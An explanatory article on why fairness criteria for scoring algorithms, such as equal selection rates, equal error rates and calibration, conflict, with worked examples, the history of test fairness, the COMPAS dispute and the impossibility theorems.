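# Why no single mathematical definition of algorithmic fairness exists, and how data, thresholds, proxies and workflow change the result

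## What do people measure when they test an algorithm for fairness?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or sort people treat different groups acceptably, and how to tell. These systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit payment, and where police look for crime. People in each group usually share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Most of the work is statistical. A tester splits a batch of decisions by group and compares the results.

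*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a practitioner picks a measure, computes a single number for it on a set of test cases, and compares that number with a fixed cutoff. A common cutoff comes from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Choosing the measure is harder than computing it, because several reasonable measures exist and they regularly give conflicting results for the same system.

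### From a score to a decision

A lender that wants to predict defaults can start with its records of past borrowers. Each record holds some facts (income, debts, payment history) and a label, which is the recorded outcome the lender wants to predict, in this case whether the borrower defaulted. A model learns from these records which facts tend to go with default, then uses a new applicant's facts to produce a score. The score is often read as a probability, so 0.7 means that about 70% of such people default. The lender then sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the system flags everyone above it. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan even if the model stays the same.

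Once the outcomes are in, a tester can sort everyone into four boxes. People who have the outcome and whom the system flagged are true positives. People who have it and whom the system missed are false negatives. Among those without the outcome, the wrongly flagged are false positives and the rest are true negatives. The four counts together make up the confusion matrix. (In practice some boxes may stay empty. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.)

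Suppose a system scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In A, 500 people have the outcome. The system flags 500 people, 300 of whom have it. In B, 400 people have the outcome, and the system flags 400 people, 240 of whom have it. The other boxes follow by subtraction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 240 |
| False negatives | 200 | 160 |
| False positives | 200 | 160 |
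| True negatives | 300 | 440 |

Every fairness measure below comes from these eight numbers. The measures differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Divide | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the outcome by everyone | 50% | 40% |
| Selection rate | flagged people by everyone | 50% | 40% |
| Predictive value | true positives by flagged people | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | false negatives by people with the outcome | 40% | 40% |
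| False positive rate | false positives by people without the outcome | 40% | 26.7% |

A vendor can truthfully report that a flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, and that the system misses 40% of real cases in both. A critic can reply, just as truthfully, that people without the outcome are one and a half times as likely to be falsely flagged in group A as in group B. Both are counting the same false positives but dividing them by different totals. The vendor divides by the number of people flagged (200 out of 500 in group A, 160 out of 400 in group B), while the critic divides by the number of people without the outcome (200 out of 500 in group A, 160 out of 600 in group B).

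### Three families of criteria

Researchers have proposed many group criteria, but most belong to one of three families. Here, G is a person's group, S is the score, D = 1 means the system flags the person, and Y = 1 means the person has the outcome. Pr(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the system flags someone in group A.

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, statistical parity or independence, hold when the system flags the same share of each group:

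Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B).

The example fails this criterion because the rates are 50% and 40%. The criterion reflects the complaint that one group receives less of something good, or more of something bad, than another. A tester can check it without outcome data, which helps when those data are missing or tainted. But because it ignores outcomes, an employer could choose carefully among the men, choose among the women at random, and still pass.

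Equal error rates, also called equalized odds or separation, hold when people with the same actual outcome face the same chance of a flag in either group:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 0, this condition requires equal false positive rates across groups. For y = 1, it requires equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates, since the two rates sum to one within each group. The example meets the condition for y = 1 but not for y = 0. The typical complaint comes from someone who would have repaid, or who had committed no fraud, but faced a higher risk of a wrong decision than a similar person in the other group. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, applies the condition only to y = 1.

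The remaining family concerns what a score or a flag is worth as evidence. Calibration within groups holds when, among people with score s, the share who have the outcome is s in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s.

If the two shares match each other but not s, the score still satisfies sufficiency, the more general condition. Predictive parity is a coarser test that pools all flagged people and requires Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1) to be the same in each group. These tests address the complaint that a score of 0.7 means different things for different groups, so an official who takes it at face value will be too harsh on some people.

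A system can be calibrated without having predictive parity, which requires flagged people in each group to have the outcome at the same rate. For example, a perfectly calibrated score might give every flagged person either 0.6 or 0.9. If 300 flagged people in one group score 0.6 and 100 score 0.9, then 270 of the 400 have the outcome, or 67.5%. If 100 flagged people in the other group score 0.6 and 300 score 0.9, the figure is 82.5%, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

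Predictive parity also leaves out the people the system did not flag. In the running example it holds exactly, since 60% of flagged people in each group have the outcome. But among unflagged people, 200 of 500 (40%) in group A have the outcome, compared with 160 of 600 (about 27%) in group B. Not being flagged is therefore weaker evidence of not having the outcome in group A than in group B, and the flag-or-no-flag decision as a whole fails sufficiency.

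A fairness test can examine decisions at one threshold or the scores themselves. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) defines independence and separation over the whole distribution of scores. Independence then requires equal selection rates at every possible threshold, and separation requires equal error rates at every threshold. Most audits check only the threshold in use, and passing at that threshold doesn't guarantee passing at any other.

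### Whether a flag helps or hurts

The figures so far don't account for what happens to people after they are flagged, which matters a good deal to them. If the system looks for benefit fraud and a flag starts an investigation, the people wronged are the false positives. Group A then has more reason to complain, because 40% of its honest claimants are investigated, compared with 26.7% in group B. The 200 fraudsters missed in group A are not wronged, though the benefits office might object to missing them.

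The same numbers could describe a hiring test, where the outcome is doing the job well and a flag means an interview. The people wronged are then the false negatives, capable applicants who were not interviewed, and they make up 40% of the capable applicants in both groups. A false positive is an applicant who gets an interview but would not do the job well, which mostly harms the employer. In other settings a false positive can also hurt the person selected, such as a borrower who gets a loan they cannot repay. If either group has a grievance about the hiring test, it is group B, because the test selects 40% of its members and 50% of group A's.

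The four-fifths ratio also depends on which decision counts as favorable. Group B's interview rate is exactly 0.8 of group A's, which is the rule's threshold. In the fraud case, the favorable decision is not being flagged. That happens to 50% of group A and 60% of group B, so group A's rate is 0.83 of group B's. Readers therefore need to know which decision is favorable to interpret the error rate or ratio in an audit.

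### The first round: tests in schools and workplaces, 1966 to 1976

These ways of measuring fairness are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded agencies, and people soon asked whether the standardized tests used for admission and hiring broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of research that followed. In that research, the test score corresponds to the model's score, and later grades or job performance correspond to the outcome.

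The first definition came from T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service. In *Test Bias* (1966), Cleary used a single line to predict college grades from test scores for all students, and called the test biased for a subgroup if its members' predicted grades were consistently too high or too low. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT at three racially integrated colleges, identifying Black students from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organization NAACP and, in some cases, class photographs. At two colleges, the lines fitted separately for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third they did, but the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition it was slightly biased in their favor. The method assumes that the grades are fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell remark that the SAT may be biased, but less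 so than the grades.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's definition of fairness and still exclude a group. He wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to the percentage of its applicants who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole showed how much the choice of fairness definition matters by working out whom a college would admit under each one. In one hypothetical case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed if admitted. The same prediction line fits both groups, so there is no bias by Cleary's definition.

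| Rule for filling the 100 places | Minority applicants admitted | Majority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted grades (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to success rates (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Predicted grades with a set bonus for minority applicants (Darlington) | 20% | 20% |

Minority applicants are about three-fifths as likely as majority applicants to succeed, but less than a fifth as likely to get in when a school admits those with the highest predicted grades. This happens because the test is imprecise. The minority average is a full standard deviation lower on the test but only half a standard deviation lower on the measure of success, and a high cutoff magnifies the larger gap.

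Cole favored the third rule in the table, which machine-learning researchers reintroduced in 2016 as equality of opportunity. Cole argued that the college, rather than its applicants, should bear the burden of a bad test. If a college selects on predicted grades and the test predicts poorly for one group, that group's able applicants lose places through no fault of their own. Under Cole's rule, the college has to admit more of them until it finds a better test. A smaller share of admitted students then succeed, but the drop was fairly small in Cole's five cases. The largest, compared with a rule that admits only on each applicant's estimated chance of success, was from 88% to 81%.

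Richard Darlington, whose set bonus appears in the last row, had by then put the rival definitions into one formula. If group membership correlates 0.2 with later success and a test correlates 0.5 with success, a fair test's correlation with group membership is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, under Cleary's definition and 0.2 under Thorndike's. A further definition, which Cole's rule also satisfies, gives 0.2 times 0.5, or 0.1, and the simplest definition gives zero. Expressing the definitions as correlations assumes normally distributed scores. Thorndike's value is the middle of the three nonzero ones, but Darlington did not expect that to bring agreement, because "psychometricians are not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions". He proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is uncorrelated with group. Cleary's definition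 also has the odd consequence that the worse a test predicts success, the more closely it must track group membership to count as fair.

Researchers did not agree on a definition of fairness. In *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973), Flaugher counted four distinct models. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added two stricter ones, which correspond to today's equal error rates and to sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. The choice among these definitions changes the result for the running example. The system passes Thorndike's test because in each group it flags exactly as many people as have the outcome. It also passes Cole's, because it finds 60% of true cases in each group, but it fails both of the 1976 criteria.

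Petersen and Novick recommended neither of their additions. They thought group parity was the wrong goal, and that an institution should state openly how much it values reducing disadvantage and then maximize expected benefit. The US Federal Aviation Administration had to defend its training program for air traffic controllers, and its 1979 report, *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, matched each definition to the people it protects. Thorndike's protects applicants as a group, Cole's (which the report credits to Darlington) protects those who would succeed, and equal predictive value protects those already hired. Simulations gave no statistical reason to prefer any of them, and the report concluded that the choice "must remain a subjective one".

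Research on formal definitions had largely stopped by then. In 2001, Cole wrote that some thirty years of work had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test is fair. The testing profession has since come to accept several views of fairness. Its current Standards set out four general ones, according to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), including equitable treatment of test takers and lack of measurement bias. Machine-learning researchers began defining many of the same quantities again around 2011, and in 2016 a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, brought news coverage to the old incompatibility between definitions.

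## Why can the main criteria not all hold at once?

The dispute that renewed attention to the old incompatibility between fairness criteria began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a news investigation. COMPAS is a family of risk scores from the company Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives each a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

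### What each side counted

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches at random and found errors in just under 4%. They counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested for a new offense within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated a medium or high score as a flag.

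| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The investigation stressed the two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, a much larger share of white defendants had not been flagged. Counting only high scores as flags lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but widened the ratio between them to about three to one.

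Northpointe replied that July by pointing to the last row. A flagged defendant's chance of rearrest was about the same in both groups, so a judge could read a flag the same way for everyone without being misled about either group. Three outside researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS on similar grounds, finding that defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates in both groups. Because COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, this was a test of sufficiency. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ran both sides' tests on the same data and confirmed both results. COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity when only scores above 4, or above any higher cutoff, were flagged, but it failed equal error rates at every cutoff.

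*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces a mistake in the data to the cutoff date. The reporters dropped people they could not follow for a full two years, unless those people had already been rearrested. The extra reoffenders raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and also raised the predictive values, but they barely affected the error rates. The false positive rate leaves out people who were rearrested, and the false negative rate changes only if the extra reoffenders were rated high-risk at a different rate from the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

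### One equation links the four rates

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings were almost unavoidable. For a group of N people with base rate p, FPR and FNR denote the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV denotes the positive predictive value.

1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. The system misses a share FNR of them, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives.
2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives. That makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, or pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV in all.
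3. The false positive rate divides that number by the people without the outcome, of whom there are (1 − p)N. The N cancels.

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors in the equation are the same for both. The first factor still differs when the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too. In the running example, group A's base rate is 50%, so its false positive rate is 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40%. Group B's base rate is 40%, so its false positive rate is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 26.7%.

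Suppose a regulator orders the operator to lower group A's false positive rate to 26.7% and keep predictive value at 60%. The equation becomes 0.267 = 1 × (0.4/0.6) × (1 − FNR), so 1 − FNR is 0.4 and group A's false negative rate rises from 40% to 60%. The table compares this with two other choices.

| Measures equal in both groups | FPR (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value and false negatives (the running example) | 40% / 26.7% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
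| Predictive value and false positives | 26.7% / 26.7% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| Both error rates | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 50% |

The operator could reach the middle row by canceling a third of group A's flags at random. That spares about 67 people who were wrongly flagged, but the system misses 100 more real cases. Raising group A's threshold would be a less wasteful way to flag fewer people, but it would normally make the remaining flags more accurate, so their predictive value would no longer match group B's. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that a calibrated score can equalize only one type of error, and that any method that does so is no better than randomizing some of the predictions. In the bottom row, the operator instead flags 80 more people in group B who don't have the outcome, which doesn't help anyone in group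 A.

Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants matched the rate for white defendants, and its positive predictive value were 59.1% for both groups, as it is for white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28% to about 70%.

Rearranging the equation shows where the conflict comes from:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − FNR)/FPR]

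The odds that a flagged person has the outcome equal the odds before the flag is considered, multiplied by the strength of the flag as evidence. Equal error rates make a flag equally strong evidence in both groups. But the groups start from different odds, which remain different when multiplied by the same number. With COMPAS, the odds of rearrest start at 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants and 0.65 to 1 for white defendants. A flag multiplies these odds by 1.61 and 2.23 respectively, bringing them to 1.70 and 1.45. The predictive values are close because a flag is stronger evidence about a white defendant than about a Black one.

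The difference in error rates matters if a flag brings a harsher penalty. Under a simple rule that Chouldechova analyzes, flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among defendants who are not rearrested, the gap in average penalty between Black and white defendants then equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds a year in jail, the COMPAS figures imply that Black defendants who were not rearrested would spend about 2.6 months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who were not rearrested. This gap is compatible with Northpointe's predictive values.

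### The theorem for scores

A flag throws away most of what a score says, so one might hope that the conflict disappears when officials use the full score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They set three conditions for a score between 0 and 1:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
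- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend equal error rates to scores. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The last two conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Because the score is calibrated, adding up everyone's scores in a group gives the number of people who have the outcome, so the group's average score is its base rate p. That average is also a weighted average of x and y:

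(1 − p)x + py = p, or x + p(y − x) = p.

Write this once for each group, with base rates p_A and p_B, and subtract:

(p_A − p_B)(y − x) = p_A − p_B.

If the base rates are equal, both sides are zero and the equation doesn't constrain x or y. If they differ, dividing both sides by their difference gives y − x = 1. Since all scores are between 0 and 1, y must be 1 and x must be 0. Everyone with the outcome therefore scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

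Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns everyone the shared base rate, which meets the conditions but is useless for telling people apart. More informative scores may or may not meet the conditions. The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, including models that use group membership, models that ignore it, and judges who estimate risks by hand. A second version of the theorem covers conditions that hold only approximately.

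### Each pair of criteria

Smola and Smola prove that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, though the exceptions vary from pair to pair. They assume that each group contains some people with the outcome and some without.

| Pair | Scores that satisfy both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
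| Independence and sufficiency | None |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that identify the outcome perfectly |

**Independence and separation.** For any threshold, let h be the share of people with the outcome who score above it, and l the share of people without the outcome who do. Separation makes h and l the same in both groups. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of ph + (1 − p)l, so the two groups' selection rates differ by (p_A − p_B)(h − l). Independence requires this difference to be zero. Since the base rates differ, h must equal l at every threshold, so scores have the same distribution for people with and without the outcome. The bottom row of the earlier table shows the gap in selection rates at one threshold. With h at 60%, l at 40% and base rates ten points apart, the selection rates are 50% and 48%.

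**Independence and sufficiency** can both hold only if the two groups have the same base rate. Under sufficiency, people with score s have the outcome at the same rate, f(s), in both groups, and averaging f over everyone in a group gives that group's base rate. Under independence, the scores are distributed identically in the two groups, so these averages are equal. When base rates differ, even a perfect score violates independence, because it selects exactly the people with the outcome, and they make up a larger share of one group.

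When base rates differ, separation and sufficiency can both hold only if the score is perfect, meaning that people with the outcome never share a score with people without it. To prove this, we can replace each score s with f(s), the rate at which people with that score have the outcome. The new score is calibrated by construction, and it keeps separation because it depends only on the old score. It therefore meets all three conditions of the theorem for scores, so it must be 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else. The original score may use other numbers, but it must also separate these people without error. A well-known earlier proof, in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, rules out perfect scores by assuming that every combination of group, score and outcome can occur. Smola and Smola drop that assumption and find that perfect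 scores are the only exception.

### Weaker tests that can hold together

No imperfect algorithm can meet the full criteria for both calibration and equal error rates, but some of the weaker, single-threshold versions are compatible. The post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) makes this point, which popular accounts often leave out. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, base rates of 50% and 40%, and a threshold of 0.5.

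| Score | Group A: people (with outcome) | Group B: people (with outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 (400) | 280 (224) |
| 0.6 | none | 160 (96) |
| 0.2 | 500 (100) | 240 (48) |
| 0.1 | none | 320 (32) |

The score is calibrated in both groups because, at every score that occurs, the share of people with the outcome equals that score. The false positive rate is 20% in both (100 of 500 and 120 of 600), and so is the false negative rate (100 of 500 and 80 of 400). This doesn't contradict the theorems. A flag is right 80% of the time in group A and about 73% in group B, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's equation requires. The average score of people with the outcome is 0.68 in group A and 0.62 in group B, which violates one of the conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues. The equality in error rates also depends on the threshold. If the threshold moves to 0.7, group B's false negative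 rate rises to 44% while group A's stays at 20%.

Equal selection rates and predictive parity can also hold together. Suppose the system in the running example flags 400 people in each group, and 240 of the 400 have the outcome. Both groups then have a selection rate of 40% and a predictive value of 60%. But because their base rates differ, 43% of the unflagged people in group A have the outcome, compared with 27% in group B, so full sufficiency fails.

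Many summaries of Chouldechova's result leave out an exception. Smola and Smola show that a yes-or-no decision can have equal error rates and predictive parity, despite unequal base rates, if it produces no false positives (or, less usefully, no true positives). For example, an imperfect fraud detector passes both tests if it catches half the fraudsters in each group and never flags an honest person.

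*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) adds the ratio of people flagged to people who have the outcome, which Thorndike wanted to equalize in 1971. When base rates differ and a decision makes both kinds of error, this ratio must differ between groups if both error rates are equal, or if predictive values are equal for both flagged and unflagged people. A system can still equalize one error rate and one predictive value, as the running example does. COMPAS did not equalize the ratio. It flagged 1.14 Black defendants for each Black defendant rearrested, and 0.88 white defendants for each white defendant rearrested.

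### What the theorems leave open

In all of these proofs, p is the recorded base rate, and Kleinberg and colleagues take the labels as given. A gap in base rates could reflect real differences in behavior, the effects of past discrimination, uneven policing or a clerical error, and the algebra would be the same. The mistake in the COMPAS data raised the overall base rate by nine percentage points with no change in anyone's behavior. Chouldechova warns that arrests are not the same as offenses, so the comparison could mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups.

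The theorems also don't show that a particular gap had to be as large as it is. The false positive rate for Black defendants in the COMPAS data is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova's equation splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the larger share of Black reoffenders flagged, and 0.85 from the slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants. The base rates fix only the first factor. The other two depend on the score and on where the county or an auditor sets the threshold, though changing them would create or widen another gap. Criminal history accounts for some of the difference. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness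 of the charge. The source of the remaining difference is unclear because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that were not in the data.

A system can easily be worse than the arithmetic requires. If the operator in the running example flagged another 100 people in group A who don't have the outcome, the group's false positive rate would rise from 40% to 60%, its predictive value would fall from 60% to 50%, and its false negative rate would not change. Two measures would get worse and none would improve, and the theorems give no reason to accept that. Miconi, who proved that every realistic predictor will look biased by some measure, cautions against using the result to excuse obvious injustice.

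## Can the conflict be reduced or avoided?

The impossibility proofs concern exact equality, so they don't show how far a real system must fall short of it. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) address this question with an equation that relates the size of the fairness violations to the score's accuracy.

### The accounting identity

The equation applies to a score that is calibrated overall: among all people with score s, both groups together, a share s have the outcome. Two kinds of gap can remain between the groups. Miscalibration is the difference in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Imbalance is the difference in average score between people with the same outcome. With both gaps measured as group A minus group B,

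weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share.

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each person's score and their outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Each gap on the left is weighted by the share of the population it covers multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is group A's share of those people. Gaps therefore count most where there are many people and the groups are evenly mixed.

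Here is a score for two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 60% and 40%.

| Group | Score | People | With the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 500 | 400 |
| A | 0.4 | 500 | 200 |
| B | 0.6 | 500 | 300 |
| B | 0.2 | 500 | 100 |

The mean squared error is 0.2 in each group. Group A accounts for 60% of the people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, a difference of 0.2, so the total is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Because the score is calibrated within both groups, all of the 0.04 comes from imbalance. Half the population has the outcome and half does not, and each half has a 60–40 mix of groups, so each half's weight is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. The two weights add up to 0.24, so the average gap between the groups' scores must be 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. The table shows the same gap. People with the outcome average 0.67 in group A and 0.50 in group B, while people without it average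 0.50 in group A, the same as those with it in group B, and 0.33 in group B.

The proof breaks the covariance of outcome and group into parts. Let Y be the outcome, Z the score, and G a variable equal to 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Let y and x be the average scores of people with and without the outcome, across both groups.

1. Some of the link between outcome and group remains among people with the same score, and the rest runs through the score: Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G).
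2. The link between score and group splits in a similar way, by outcome: Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + (y − x) × Cov(Y, G).
3. For a score that is calibrated overall, y − x = 1 − MSE/Var(Y), where MSE is the mean squared error.

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × Cov(Y, G)/Var(Y), where Cov(Y, G)/Var(Y) is the difference in group share. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, either the mean squared error is zero or the base rates are equal, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

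### What better prediction can do

A developer usually can't change the difference in group share, which depends on the population and the labels, but may be able to reduce the error. If better data halved the error to 0.1 in each group, the total would fall to 0.02 and the average gap to 0.08.

Adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged only shift the total between imbalance and miscalibration. Suppose a different score gives 0.72 to 72% of the people with the outcome and 28% of those without it, in both groups, and gives everyone else 0.28. Its error is also 0.2. People with the same outcome now have the same average score in both groups, so the imbalance is gone. But among people who score 0.72, about 80% of group A and 64% of group B have the outcome, so the 0.04 is now miscalibration.

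Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, which also depends on group size. If group A were 5% of the population, the total in the example would drop from 0.04 to about 0.008, even though the gap between the groups' average scores stayed at 0.17. The total works for comparing two models on the same people, but it is a poor way to compare two populations.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and on three other standard datasets, covering income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model on increasing numbers of features, and the measured violations tracked the predicted total as it shrank. Because the identity is algebraic, this mainly confirms that ordinary samples are large enough to estimate it. Their second experiment, which applied off-the-shelf fairness methods from two software libraries, is more informative. Methods that reduced one violation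 tended to increase another and also to lower accuracy, so the total grew. When they penalized imbalance directly, raising the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration by more.

Better prediction has limits too. Than (2026) points out in *No-Free-Fairness* that some outcomes are inherently uncertain, and that if one group's outcomes are harder to predict, a rule with equal error for every group can do no better overall than it does for that group. Small groups are also harder to learn from a limited sample, even when every label is correct.

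### Keeping calibration and matching one error rate

A developer might keep calibration within groups and require only one type of error rate to match across them. Pleiss and colleagues worked out the drawbacks of this approach. They define a score's false positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome, and its false negative rate as one minus the average score of people with it. In the group with the lower error rate, their method picks some members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate.

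In the example with an error of 0.1 in each group, the false positive rate is 0.25 in group A and 0.17 in group B. Equalizing these rates requires discarding the scores of about 36% of group B. This raises group B's false negative rate from 0.25 to 0.375, while group A's stays at 0.17, so the gap in false negative rates grows from 0.08 to 0.21. The total rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and nobody in group A is better off. With the original error of 0.2, the method cannot equalize the rates, because group B's false positive rate would have to rise from 0.33 to 0.50, and discarding every score in the group raises it only to 0.40.

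Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle with COMPAS. The score for white defendants would have had to be worse than one that gives everyone the base rate to match the false positive rate for Black defendants. On income data, they equalized false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. They had little trouble only with a heart disease dataset, where they equalized a weighted sum of the two error rates between middle-aged and older adults. That sum was nearly equal for the two groups to begin with.

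### Different tests for the score and the decision

Those results are about average scores, but many officials act only on whether a score crosses a threshold. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) therefore require the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates across groups. The four-score example in the previous section meets both conditions at a threshold of 0.5.

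They also determined when a calibrated score can produce decisions with equal error rates. In each group, people above the threshold must have the outcome at least as often as the threshold implies, and people below it must have it less often. The developer therefore needs a decision rule that has equal error rates across groups and is accurate enough to meet these conditions. Suppose the base rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B, and the threshold is 0.5. A rule with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups qualifies. A rule with both rates at 45% does not, because only 45% of the people it flags in group B have the outcome, which is below the 50% that the threshold requires.

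On COMPAS, the method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the score calibrated. In a lending example, with applicants grouped by education, it produced more profit than leaving out the sensitive features, and more creditworthy applicants got loans.

This approach leaves predictive values unequal, as in the four-score example. It also makes decisions less accurate than they could be, and the developer needs to know each person's group to build the score. The guarantee holds at only one threshold, so a judge or lender who prefers a different one can't rely on it.

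### Accepting small gaps

Few regulators would insist that error rates match exactly across groups, and allowing small differences can reduce the conflict. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that, with a margin of five percentage points, false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values could all be balanced between groups whose base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20.

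The running example had a 13-point gap in false positive rates and no gap in the other two measures. The version below has the same group sizes and base rates, but its gaps are at most five points on all three measures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 256 |
| False positives | 180 | 189 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 31.5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 36% |
| Predictive value | 62.5% | 57.5% |

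Reaching this result requires slightly better prediction, since group A has 20 fewer false positives than before and the same number of true positives. The remaining gaps can still matter at scale. If an agency screened 100,000 honest people in each group, it would wrongly flag 4,500 more people in group A than in the other group.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people whom a system could flag within the margin. Of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, only three had no solution. One involved a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. US data on travel time by race had a slightly larger gap but did have a solution, because the base rates were closer to 50%. Solutions were also easier to find when the system flagged fewer people, since its flags could then be more accurate. Splitting people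 by both race and sex made the search harder, because base rates usually differ more between smaller groups.

The search used the recorded outcomes, which no model has when it makes predictions. It therefore showed that an acceptable set of people existed, but not whether anyone could train a model to find it.

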